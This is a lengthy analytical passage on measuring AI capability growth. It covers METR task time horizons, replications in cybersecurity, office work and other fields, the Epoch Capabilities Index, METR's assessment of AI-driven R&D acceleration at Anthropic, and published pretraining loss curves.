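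The label "reasoning" also covers more than one change. Over the same few months, companies had models do more computation when answering and used more reinforcement learning. The split shows when growth changed, but not which of these changes was responsible.

Epoch AI's other reservation, which matters more for the general claim, is that the three metrics that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted these fields, and a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up. WeirdML V2 is also scored automatically, so it doesn't test this.

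None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the study isn't evidence against an eventual plateau. It does count against a single exponential from 2023 onwards, at least on three of the four metrics.

### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth doesn't rely on fitting any data. If AI eventually becomes able to do every task a person can do, however long, at least half the time, its time horizon will be infinite, because no task will be long enough to bring its success rate below 50%. An exponential is finite on every date, so the horizon would have to exceed any exponential trend by the time such an AI arrived. Thomas Kwa calls this a good argument in his January 2026 note for METR.

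The AI 2027 scenario's forecasters gave this argument a simple form, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the previous time, infinitely many doublings fit into

*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … = *d*/(1 − *r*) months

This is a hyperbola, with *T* at the end of that period. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, and the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

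| Each doubling takes | Horizon after one year | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | About 400 hours | Never |
| 1% less time than the last | About 415 hours | 2056 |
| 5% less | About 470 hours | 2032 |
| 10% less | About 575 hours | 2029 |

After a year, the four predictions differ by less than a factor of 1.5, well within the error of a single measurement. But they disagree widely on when the horizon becomes infinite, with the earliest date being 2029 and at least one curve never getting there. Kwa reports that this one setting can move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that METR has little data on the setting.

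When METR published GPT-5's horizons in August 2025, tdo pointed out that AI 2027's accelerating curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes by METR's later estimate, given by a METR researcher in a comment on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. These results count against that curve's combination of starting point and rate of acceleration, but a slower acceleration could still fit.

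The premise about human ability also needs qualifying, because people fail at long tasks too. If METR scored its own contractors as it scores models, they might have a finite 50% horizon, and an AI that exactly matched them would have the same horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's actual success rates at each task length instead of a fixed 50%. It finds little support so far for faster-than-exponential growth on METR's measure, but more on the human-relative one. METR distrusts the human success rates because its contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

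Cotra gives a more practical reason why time horizons might grow without limit. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project can be divided fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always has to be. If most very long tasks are made up of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning and others doing the work.

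She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams. She is unsure how far it will go. A colleague has suggested measuring how long a large team would need, so that divisible projects would not count as enormously hard. On that scale, the same progress might show no upward bend.

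AI could also speed up the research that improves AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Even if the estimate is right, one speed-up could be a second break between two exponentials. A curve that keeps bending upwards would require another speed-up, then another after a shorter interval.

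## Repeating the measurement in other fields

Nearly all the horizons so far come from METR's own software tasks. To test the general claim, METR has also calculated horizons from other people's benchmarks, and researchers in cybersecurity and labour economics have run their own tests.

### Getting a horizon from someone else's benchmark

To yield a time horizon, a benchmark needs human times, measured or at least estimated, and they have to vary enough to fit a curve. Models also have to fail more often as tasks get longer. For its cross-domain study of July 2025, METR picked nine existing benchmarks with some information on human times and public scores for many frontier models. It fitted a version of its usual curve that allows for lucky guesses:

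*p*(*t*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) · σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, such as one in four on a question with four options, and the other symbols are as before. Where scores for separate difficulty levels were available, METR could estimate both the horizon *h* and the slope β. Many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For those, METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

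The assumed slope matters most when scores are high. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 30 minutes and guessing never works:

| Overall score | Horizon if β is 0.6 | Horizon if β is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 2.5 hours | 67 minutes |
| 95% | 15 hours | 2.7 hours |

The shortcut assumes a slope of 0.6, which gives a model that scores 95% a horizon of 15 hours on a benchmark with no task longer than half an hour. METR ran into this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks whose true slope is much steeper, and got a horizon for OpenAI's o4-mini that was far too long. On METR's own tasks, though, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

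### SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues had already tried one outside benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in their original paper. It consists of real problems from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib. Its human times come from annotators, whom OpenAI asked to estimate how long an engineer familiar with the code would need.

Horizons on SWE-bench Verified rose roughly exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, doubling about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 was 104 days. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to SWE-bench Verified's annotators, who underestimated how long the problems took METR's contractors, most of all for the easiest ones. Weaker models mostly solve easy problems, so their horizons come out too short and growth looks faster than it was.

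This explanation doesn't require a huge error. A 70-day doubling time gives 5.2 doublings in a year and a 104-day one gives 3.5, so the whole gap would disappear if the annotators had underestimated the time needed for easy problems by a factor about three times as large as for hard ones. The replication is decent evidence of fast growth on tasks that METR didn't write, but the 70-day figure is probably wrong.

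### METR's results in July 2025

The human times in the cross-domain study are rougher still:

| Benchmark | What models do | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer difficult science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH | Solve contest problems | Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and solved 24 |
| Mock AIME | Solve harder contest problems | Kwa's estimate of how contestants should divide three hours among 15 questions |
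| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming problems | Kwa's typical times on similar problems: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| WebArena | Complete errands on websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Tesla FSD | Drive a car | Distance driven, converted to time |
| Video-MME | Answer questions about videos | Length of the video |

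On the science, mathematics and programming benchmarks, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. The horizon on Mock AIME was among the fastest-growing, doubling about every three months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months.

Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, at around a minute or two, but grew at a similar rate. That fits the general claim, with computer use about two years behind. Part of the lag may come from clumsy tools, as OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined. That might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen. Both benchmarks provided only overall scores, so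 METR had to assume their slopes.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, improved much more slowly. METR used drivers' reports of how far the car travelled before they had to take over, and treated an hour without a takeover as success on an hour-long task. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the horizon, meaning the length of drive the car has an even chance of completing, is ln 2 (about 0.69) times the average interval between failures. This horizon doubled about every 20 months. Drivers may turn FSD on only where they trust it. METR thinks Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

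METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This does not show that growth was exponential in every field, because METR describes each benchmark's result as fairly noisy. The choice of fields probably also favours fast growth, since benchmark makers, including METR, tend to pick work where they expect progress soon. As METR notes, management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and these benchmarks barely test the skills they require.

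Many of the horizons were also longer than the longest tasks available. METR assumed that the longest LiveCodeBench problems take 80 minutes, so any longer horizon on that benchmark is an extrapolation. Under Kwa's assumptions, an attempt at the hardest Mock AIME question takes about 24 minutes. METR counts the question as a task of roughly four hours only because it adds the time of everyone who fails before somebody succeeds, and it assumes that nine in ten strong contestants fail.

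The doubling times are more reliable because they mostly describe growth within the range of task lengths tested. METR calculated them from the dates when each trend passed the shortest and longest 2% of a benchmark's tasks.

### When longer tasks are not harder

Video understanding failed METR's test of whether a time horizon is meaningful. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slight decline to 50% accuracy would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the comparison.

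METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models had a β below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28. Gemini's two scores imply a β of roughly 0.15. People can also skip through an hour-long video to find an answer, so the video's length is a poor measure of how long they need.

METR tested whether long videos might be easy because most of the footage is irrelevant. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the necessary footage, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

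Price predicted success no better than video length did. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with how much a job paid. METR had expected a clearer pattern because human time predicts success best in software. It thinks a plain success percentage may be more informative than a time horizon in cases like these.

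### Cybersecurity

Several groups have measured horizons for a close neighbour of software engineering, offensive cybersecurity, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

The first estimate came from *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to five benchmarks. The horizon was doubling about every five months, but the best models had reached only six minutes, while METR's software horizon was then about an hour and a half. A reader objected that the human times for one benchmark, Cybench, came from hacking competitions and so were not comparable with the other human times. Peters agreed and added that these times had been the main anchor for other estimates, which could explain much of the gap between the two horizons. Each model also had only one attempt per task. Peters listed this as a weakness in *Extending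 cyber task horizons* (2025), which announced a larger follow-up with Jack Payne.

In spring 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, published a study using seven benchmarks and 291 tasks. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the human completion times. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the study's doubling times as 9.8 months for frontier models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, both above the trend lines.

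Combining the two studies into one trend would be a mistake, because going from six minutes in mid-2025 to 3.2 hours in early 2026 takes five doublings in about eight months, far faster than either study found. Most of that jump must come from differences in the tasks and human completion times. Time horizons from different studies are therefore hard to compare even within one field, and only growth measured on the same tasks is very useful.

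The number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model may process also has a large effect on its horizon. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's recent growth rate, an increase of that size would take ten months.

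The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed security experts as they completed over a third of its own tasks. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and its November 2025 estimate for cybersecurity horizons was the same. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for models since late 2024. AISI measured this at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The 4.7-month estimate is close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's 80% software horizons for the same period.

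Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend. AISI doesn't know whether they began a faster trend, and it can't find out with its tasks because the longest takes 12 hours and only six take eight or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

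The limit makes models comparable, but it probably hides some of the growth. AISI has found that recent models gain more than older ones from a larger budget, so a fixed budget lowers the newest models' results the most.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index that doesn't use human completion times. On this index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend. The jump is therefore unlikely to come from AISI's few long tasks or its human completion times. However, most of the benchmarks test how well models exploit weaknesses, not how well they find them.

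### Thousands of office tasks and a nearly flat curve

The broadest test outside software is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks people do in each occupation. They kept the tasks where, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote up to two concrete examples of each. Five of the 41 models tested attempted each of the more than 12,000 examples. People with experience of the work then estimated how long each example would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits, counted as success.

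The time a task takes humans predicted success poorly. A tenfold increase in that time lowered the natural logarithm of the odds of success by only 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. The decline per doubling was about 0.08, a third of the cut-off METR had used to exclude benchmarks. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same formula to METR's data, the decline per tenfold increase was 1.08, four times as steep.

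They nevertheless calculated a doubling time, and it came out at 2.7 months, faster than METR's. But they warn against relying on it, for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models' success rate on tasks of 1.5 hours rose from about 60% to 70%. This table converts that one improvement into task length using different slopes:

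| Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | Equivalent increase in task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (METR's tasks) | 2.6-fold | 11 months |
| 0.27 (the office tasks) | 43-fold | 2.8 months |
| 0.05 (imaginary) | Nearly 700 million-fold | About two weeks |

The flatter the curve of success rate against human time, the faster the horizon appears to grow for the same small improvement in success rate. If human time had no effect on success, the slightest gain would make the horizon infinite. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

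The comparison with software reverses when improvement is measured in odds. The rise from 60% to 70% implies that the odds double about every two years. On METR's tasks, they double about every eight months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, as in the original trend. The survey period covers less than one doubling of the odds, which is enough to show steady improvement but too little to test whether it is exponential.

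The horizons are just as unstable. An earlier version of the paper, which Clark summarises, put the 50% horizon at three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024. The figures in the July version imply about 20 hours or more for the same period. By late 2025 the implied 50% horizon is many hundreds of hours, much longer than nearly all the tasks in the survey, while the 80% horizon is still under five minutes.

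Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons for the flat curve. Dropping METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Inconsistent ratings would also flatten it. They favor the explanation that METR's tasks are more deterministic, with clearer right answers, whereas office work is more varied.

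The subject alone can't explain it, since the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as the overall figure. The format may matter more. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, the models couldn't open files or use other software, and Mertens and colleagues told them to answer in at most 700 words. The computer and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average, and people presumably spend some of that time gathering information and working with files, which the survey left out. An agent that had to do the whole job might well show a steeper curve.

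Nguyen and Fithian cite both this survey and METR's video results as cases where human time predicts AI success poorly. They add that a single difficulty score can still be useful in such fields, and that for robotics, human time may not be the best way to express difficulty. The estimates below also cover different years, so they don't rank the fields by speed.

| Field | Doubling time | Models released | Main weakness |
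|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming | 2–6 months | Up to mid-2025, with different starting dates | Rough human times; some horizons beyond the longest tasks |
| Open-source software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | About 70 days | Late 2023 to 2024 | Annotators underestimated easy problems most |
| Computer use | Similar to the fields above | Up to early 2025 | Assumed slope; only two benchmarks |
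| Self-driving (Tesla) | About 20 months | Up to mid-2025 | Drivers' own reports, from one company's cars |
| Video understanding | None | Up to mid-2025 | Longer videos are barely harder |
| Cybersecurity, first estimate | About 5 months | About 2020 to mid-2025 | Estimated human times; one attempt per task |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus Research | 9.8 months; 5.7 months since 2024 | 2019 to early 2026 | Horizons depend heavily on the token limit |
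| Cybersecurity, UK government tests (80% horizon) | 4.7 months | Late 2024 to February 2026 | Only six tasks of eight hours or more |
| Text-based office tasks | 2.7 months | Spring 2024 to autumn 2025 | Nearly flat curve makes the figure misleading |

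## Comparing the trend with broad indices and training loss

Few benchmarks record how long their questions take people, so METR's method works in only a handful of fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) requires only scores, so it can combine dozens of benchmarks into one long series. Pretraining loss requires no tasks, because it measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers can therefore use both to check METR's trend without human completion times.

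### How the ECI joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They model the score of an AI model on a benchmark as

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is the benchmark's slope and σ is the logistic function again. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means the questions are about equally hard, so scores go from near zero to near 100% over a short range of capability. The method chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. It does not use release dates or the amount of computing used in training.

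Take three imaginary models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1. Only Model 2 has attempted both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model 3 | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at zero, Model 1, which scores 50% on it, has a capability of zero. Model 2 scores 88% on the same benchmark. That is odds of about 7.3 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2, so its capability is 2. Model 2 also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, where the logarithm of its odds is −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model 3 scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability one unit above the difficulty, at 4. Models 1 and 3 have no test in common, but they can be compared because Model 2 took both benchmarks.

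The spacing between the models depends on the benchmarks' slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and Model 3's capability would be 3, so the second step would be half the size of the first. Running Model 1 on the hard benchmark would show which slope is right, since the model should score about 5% with a slope of 1 and under 1% with a slope of 2. On a test of 100 questions, that is about five correct answers versus one. A few correct answers from a low-scoring model can therefore determine whether progress looks steady or slowing.

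Real data contains far more overlap. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The fitted values explain most of the variation in scores, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Their difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are less reliable because most models score near zero on them. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

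A single ECI score per model also omits differences between skills. Claude models do better than their ECI scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a set of open-source software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence. The ECI is broader than METR's task set, but it is still an average over what people have found convenient to test.

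### Equal steps on a scale without a true zero

The capability score of frontier models has risen roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The published ECI uses the same method but a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points and the trend is about 13 ECI points a year.

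A straight line on this scale can't show exponential growth by itself. The zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning, and Ho and colleagues fixed the unit by setting that benchmark's slope to 1. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is about 1.7 times GPT-4's 1.60, but on the ECI's scale the two models score about 150 and 125, a ratio of only 1.2.

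Converting scores into odds does produce an exponential, but the doubling time depends on the benchmark, so there is no single figure to compare with METR's. On WinoGrande, where the slope is 0.55 log-odds units a year, the odds of a correct answer double every 15 months. On a benchmark with three times that slope, they double every five months.

If the ECI rises by eight points in one year and 16 in the next, the second rise would still be twice as large as the first if the index used a different zero or unit. The index is therefore useful for finding accelerations, provided the fitted slopes are about right.

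To give the scores a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both measurements and kept the rest for checking:

*H* = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes

The R² was 0.85. Most individual benchmarks predicted time horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. The table shows the formula's results for five models alongside the horizons METR originally measured.

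| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The formula turns the trend of 0.55 units a year into a doubling time of about four months, although the main text of the paper gives five. The exponential comes from the formula, which Ho and colleagues fitted to METR's numbers, so it isn't independent evidence of exponential growth. The comparison does show that models are in nearly the same order, with similar spacing, on METR's tasks and on dozens of tests that other people wrote and scored without timing anyone.

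dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, suggests a reason to be suspicious even of the straight line. Benchmark makers react to what current models can do, and companies train their models with the benchmarks in mind. An index built from those benchmarks might tend to produce straight lines whatever the models' underlying progress looked like.

### The speed-up of 2024

When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024. Frontier scores rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 after, 1.95 times as fast. In ECI points, the rate rose from about eight a year to about 16. Under their formula, this corresponds to a drop in the time horizon's doubling time from 6.4 months to 3.3, close to the change METR saw in its own data.

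The evidence for this is weaker than the close match suggests. Ho and colleagues had set a twofold speed-up as the threshold for reporting an acceleration, and 1.95 is just below it. When they ran their procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a warning that needs to be confirmed with other evidence.

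Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provided some confirmation with more data. It put the ECI's speed-up at 90%, again from April 2024, and found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon from October 2024. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves also favoured separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. April 2024 is several months before the first reasoning models, which makes it harder to credit them with the whole change, but few models set records around that time, so the exact date is probably unreliable. Every model that set a record on the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

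The industry-wide speed-up in 2024 may also have come mostly from OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist split the ECI by developer in late 2026 and found the speed-up in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. OpenAI then pulled ahead, so its models set the frontier trend. The slope for Anthropic's models also about doubled, but not until late 2025.

### Anthropic's index

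The assessment that produced the 1.9-fold figure used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

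Two estimates from that work are easy to confuse. The statistical estimate is that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Both estimates concern well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted that restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

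The statistical estimate depends on choices that outsiders could reasonably make differently. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

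The redactions matter most for judging what is causing the acceleration. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other things. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration therefore rests largely on its own judgment.

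dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found another pattern that fits well. Anthropic's scores jump with Claude Mythos, its largest family of models, and then rise at about 1.63 times the earlier slope. If the faster slope begins ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to benefit from using it, the figure is 1.69. METR had rejected a jump alone, but dprkay's version has both a jump and a change of slope. Its author excluded the smaller Sonnet models and drew the lines by choice as much as by calculation, so it shows that the data permit this reading and little more.

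The two readings give slightly different forecasts, because a jump raises the score once while a steeper slope keeps raising it. dprkay gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. A slope 1.63 times the old one would give about 25. After one more year, the forecasts would differ by only about four points, so it could take a while to tell which reading is right. dprkay concludes that METR is probably right about the current pace, but that a speed-up factor of about 1.5 describes much of 2026 better.

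nostalgebraist's objection is to the cause. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 came before coding agents were good enough to help much with research, so few people attributed it to AI. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused it, the same technique reaching Anthropic a year later could explain Anthropic's speed-up too. The frontier would then have doubled its pace once, with a different company in the lead each time, instead of doubling it twice.

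METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits that account fairly well, and so do its time horizons. If the formula from Ho and colleagues still held, doubling the index's slope would halve the horizon's doubling time. On the TH1.1 tasks, the horizon of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days. Halving that gives about 2.2 months, barely inside the interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months reported for TH2. A 1.4-fold speed-up gives about three months, well inside that interval. This check is rough because the task sets differ, but the time horizon offers little support for a second doubling of pace across the whole industry.

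OpenAI has its own version of the index, the OpenAI ECI. *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's report on how coding agents affect its research, lists the index as an output of that research, alongside lines of code changed and experiments run. Of those outputs, only the index bears directly on growth in capability, because a company whose agents write ten times as much code and run ten times as many experiments may still improve its models no faster than before.

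### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. If the model gives a probability of 50% to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 10% the loss would be 2.3, and at 100% it would be zero. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

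Lower loss is better, but it can't fall to zero because even a perfect model couldn't predict everything people write. The test text has to be new to the model, since a model that had memorised it would get a very low loss without being better at predicting other text.

Unlike benchmarks, loss doesn't require anyone to write harder questions as models improve, and it doesn't saturate in the same way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), because it helps a company forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Companies rarely publish a model's loss, since it shows competitors how they are doing.

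### Two companies' loss curves

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, broke with that habit on 22 November 2026, when he published the losses of 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, as part of a proposal that companies agree on common limits. All the losses were measured on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase, which was kept out of the training data.

In the METR report *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Until February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Loss fell by about 0.07 over the first period, which lasted a little over three years. At the new rate, the same reduction takes less than six months.

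Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone tracking loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI's progress had nearly stopped. Within that period, however, METR's time horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4 to more than two hours for GPT-5, and the ECI began to rise faster.

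The exact shape of the curve is open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some early progress. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A test made of code may also exaggerate general progress if newer models saw more code in training. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as the sort of detail that companies now work on.

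Even if the bend is real, it may reflect a temporary recovery at OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, as industry analysts widely reported. In March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company in that position would apply its backlog of improvements using computing it already had, and its models' loss would drop quickly for a while. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR's report for omitting it.

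Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. It runs from the first Claude of 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index. Loss falls over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. One unreleased model is not enough to tell whether Anthropic's trend has bent as OpenAI's did.

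### Gains that loss misses

After pretraining, companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect these gains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, lists the losses and index scores that Kaplan used to illustrate this. The last column of the table gives the capability scores from Ho and colleagues, converted into ECI points.

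| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Score from Ho and colleagues, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 141 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

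(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.)

The three Sonnet models gained ten points in about eight months with almost no change in loss. Anthropic chose these examples and calculated the index itself, but Ho and colleagues had published nearly the same scores a year earlier from public benchmark results. The gains are therefore not an artifact of Anthropic's index.

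OpenAI's models are a clearer example. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but their index scores differ by more than 15 points, or nearly two years of progress at the pace before April 2024. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Its advantage in loss is also small. GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, typically gives the right token a probability of 41.6%, compared with 40.6% for o3, with a loss of 0.902.

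Kaplan adds that a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by changing its training setup. This matters mainly for Pachocki's proposed limits, but it also means that small differences in loss between models from different periods may reflect changes in method.

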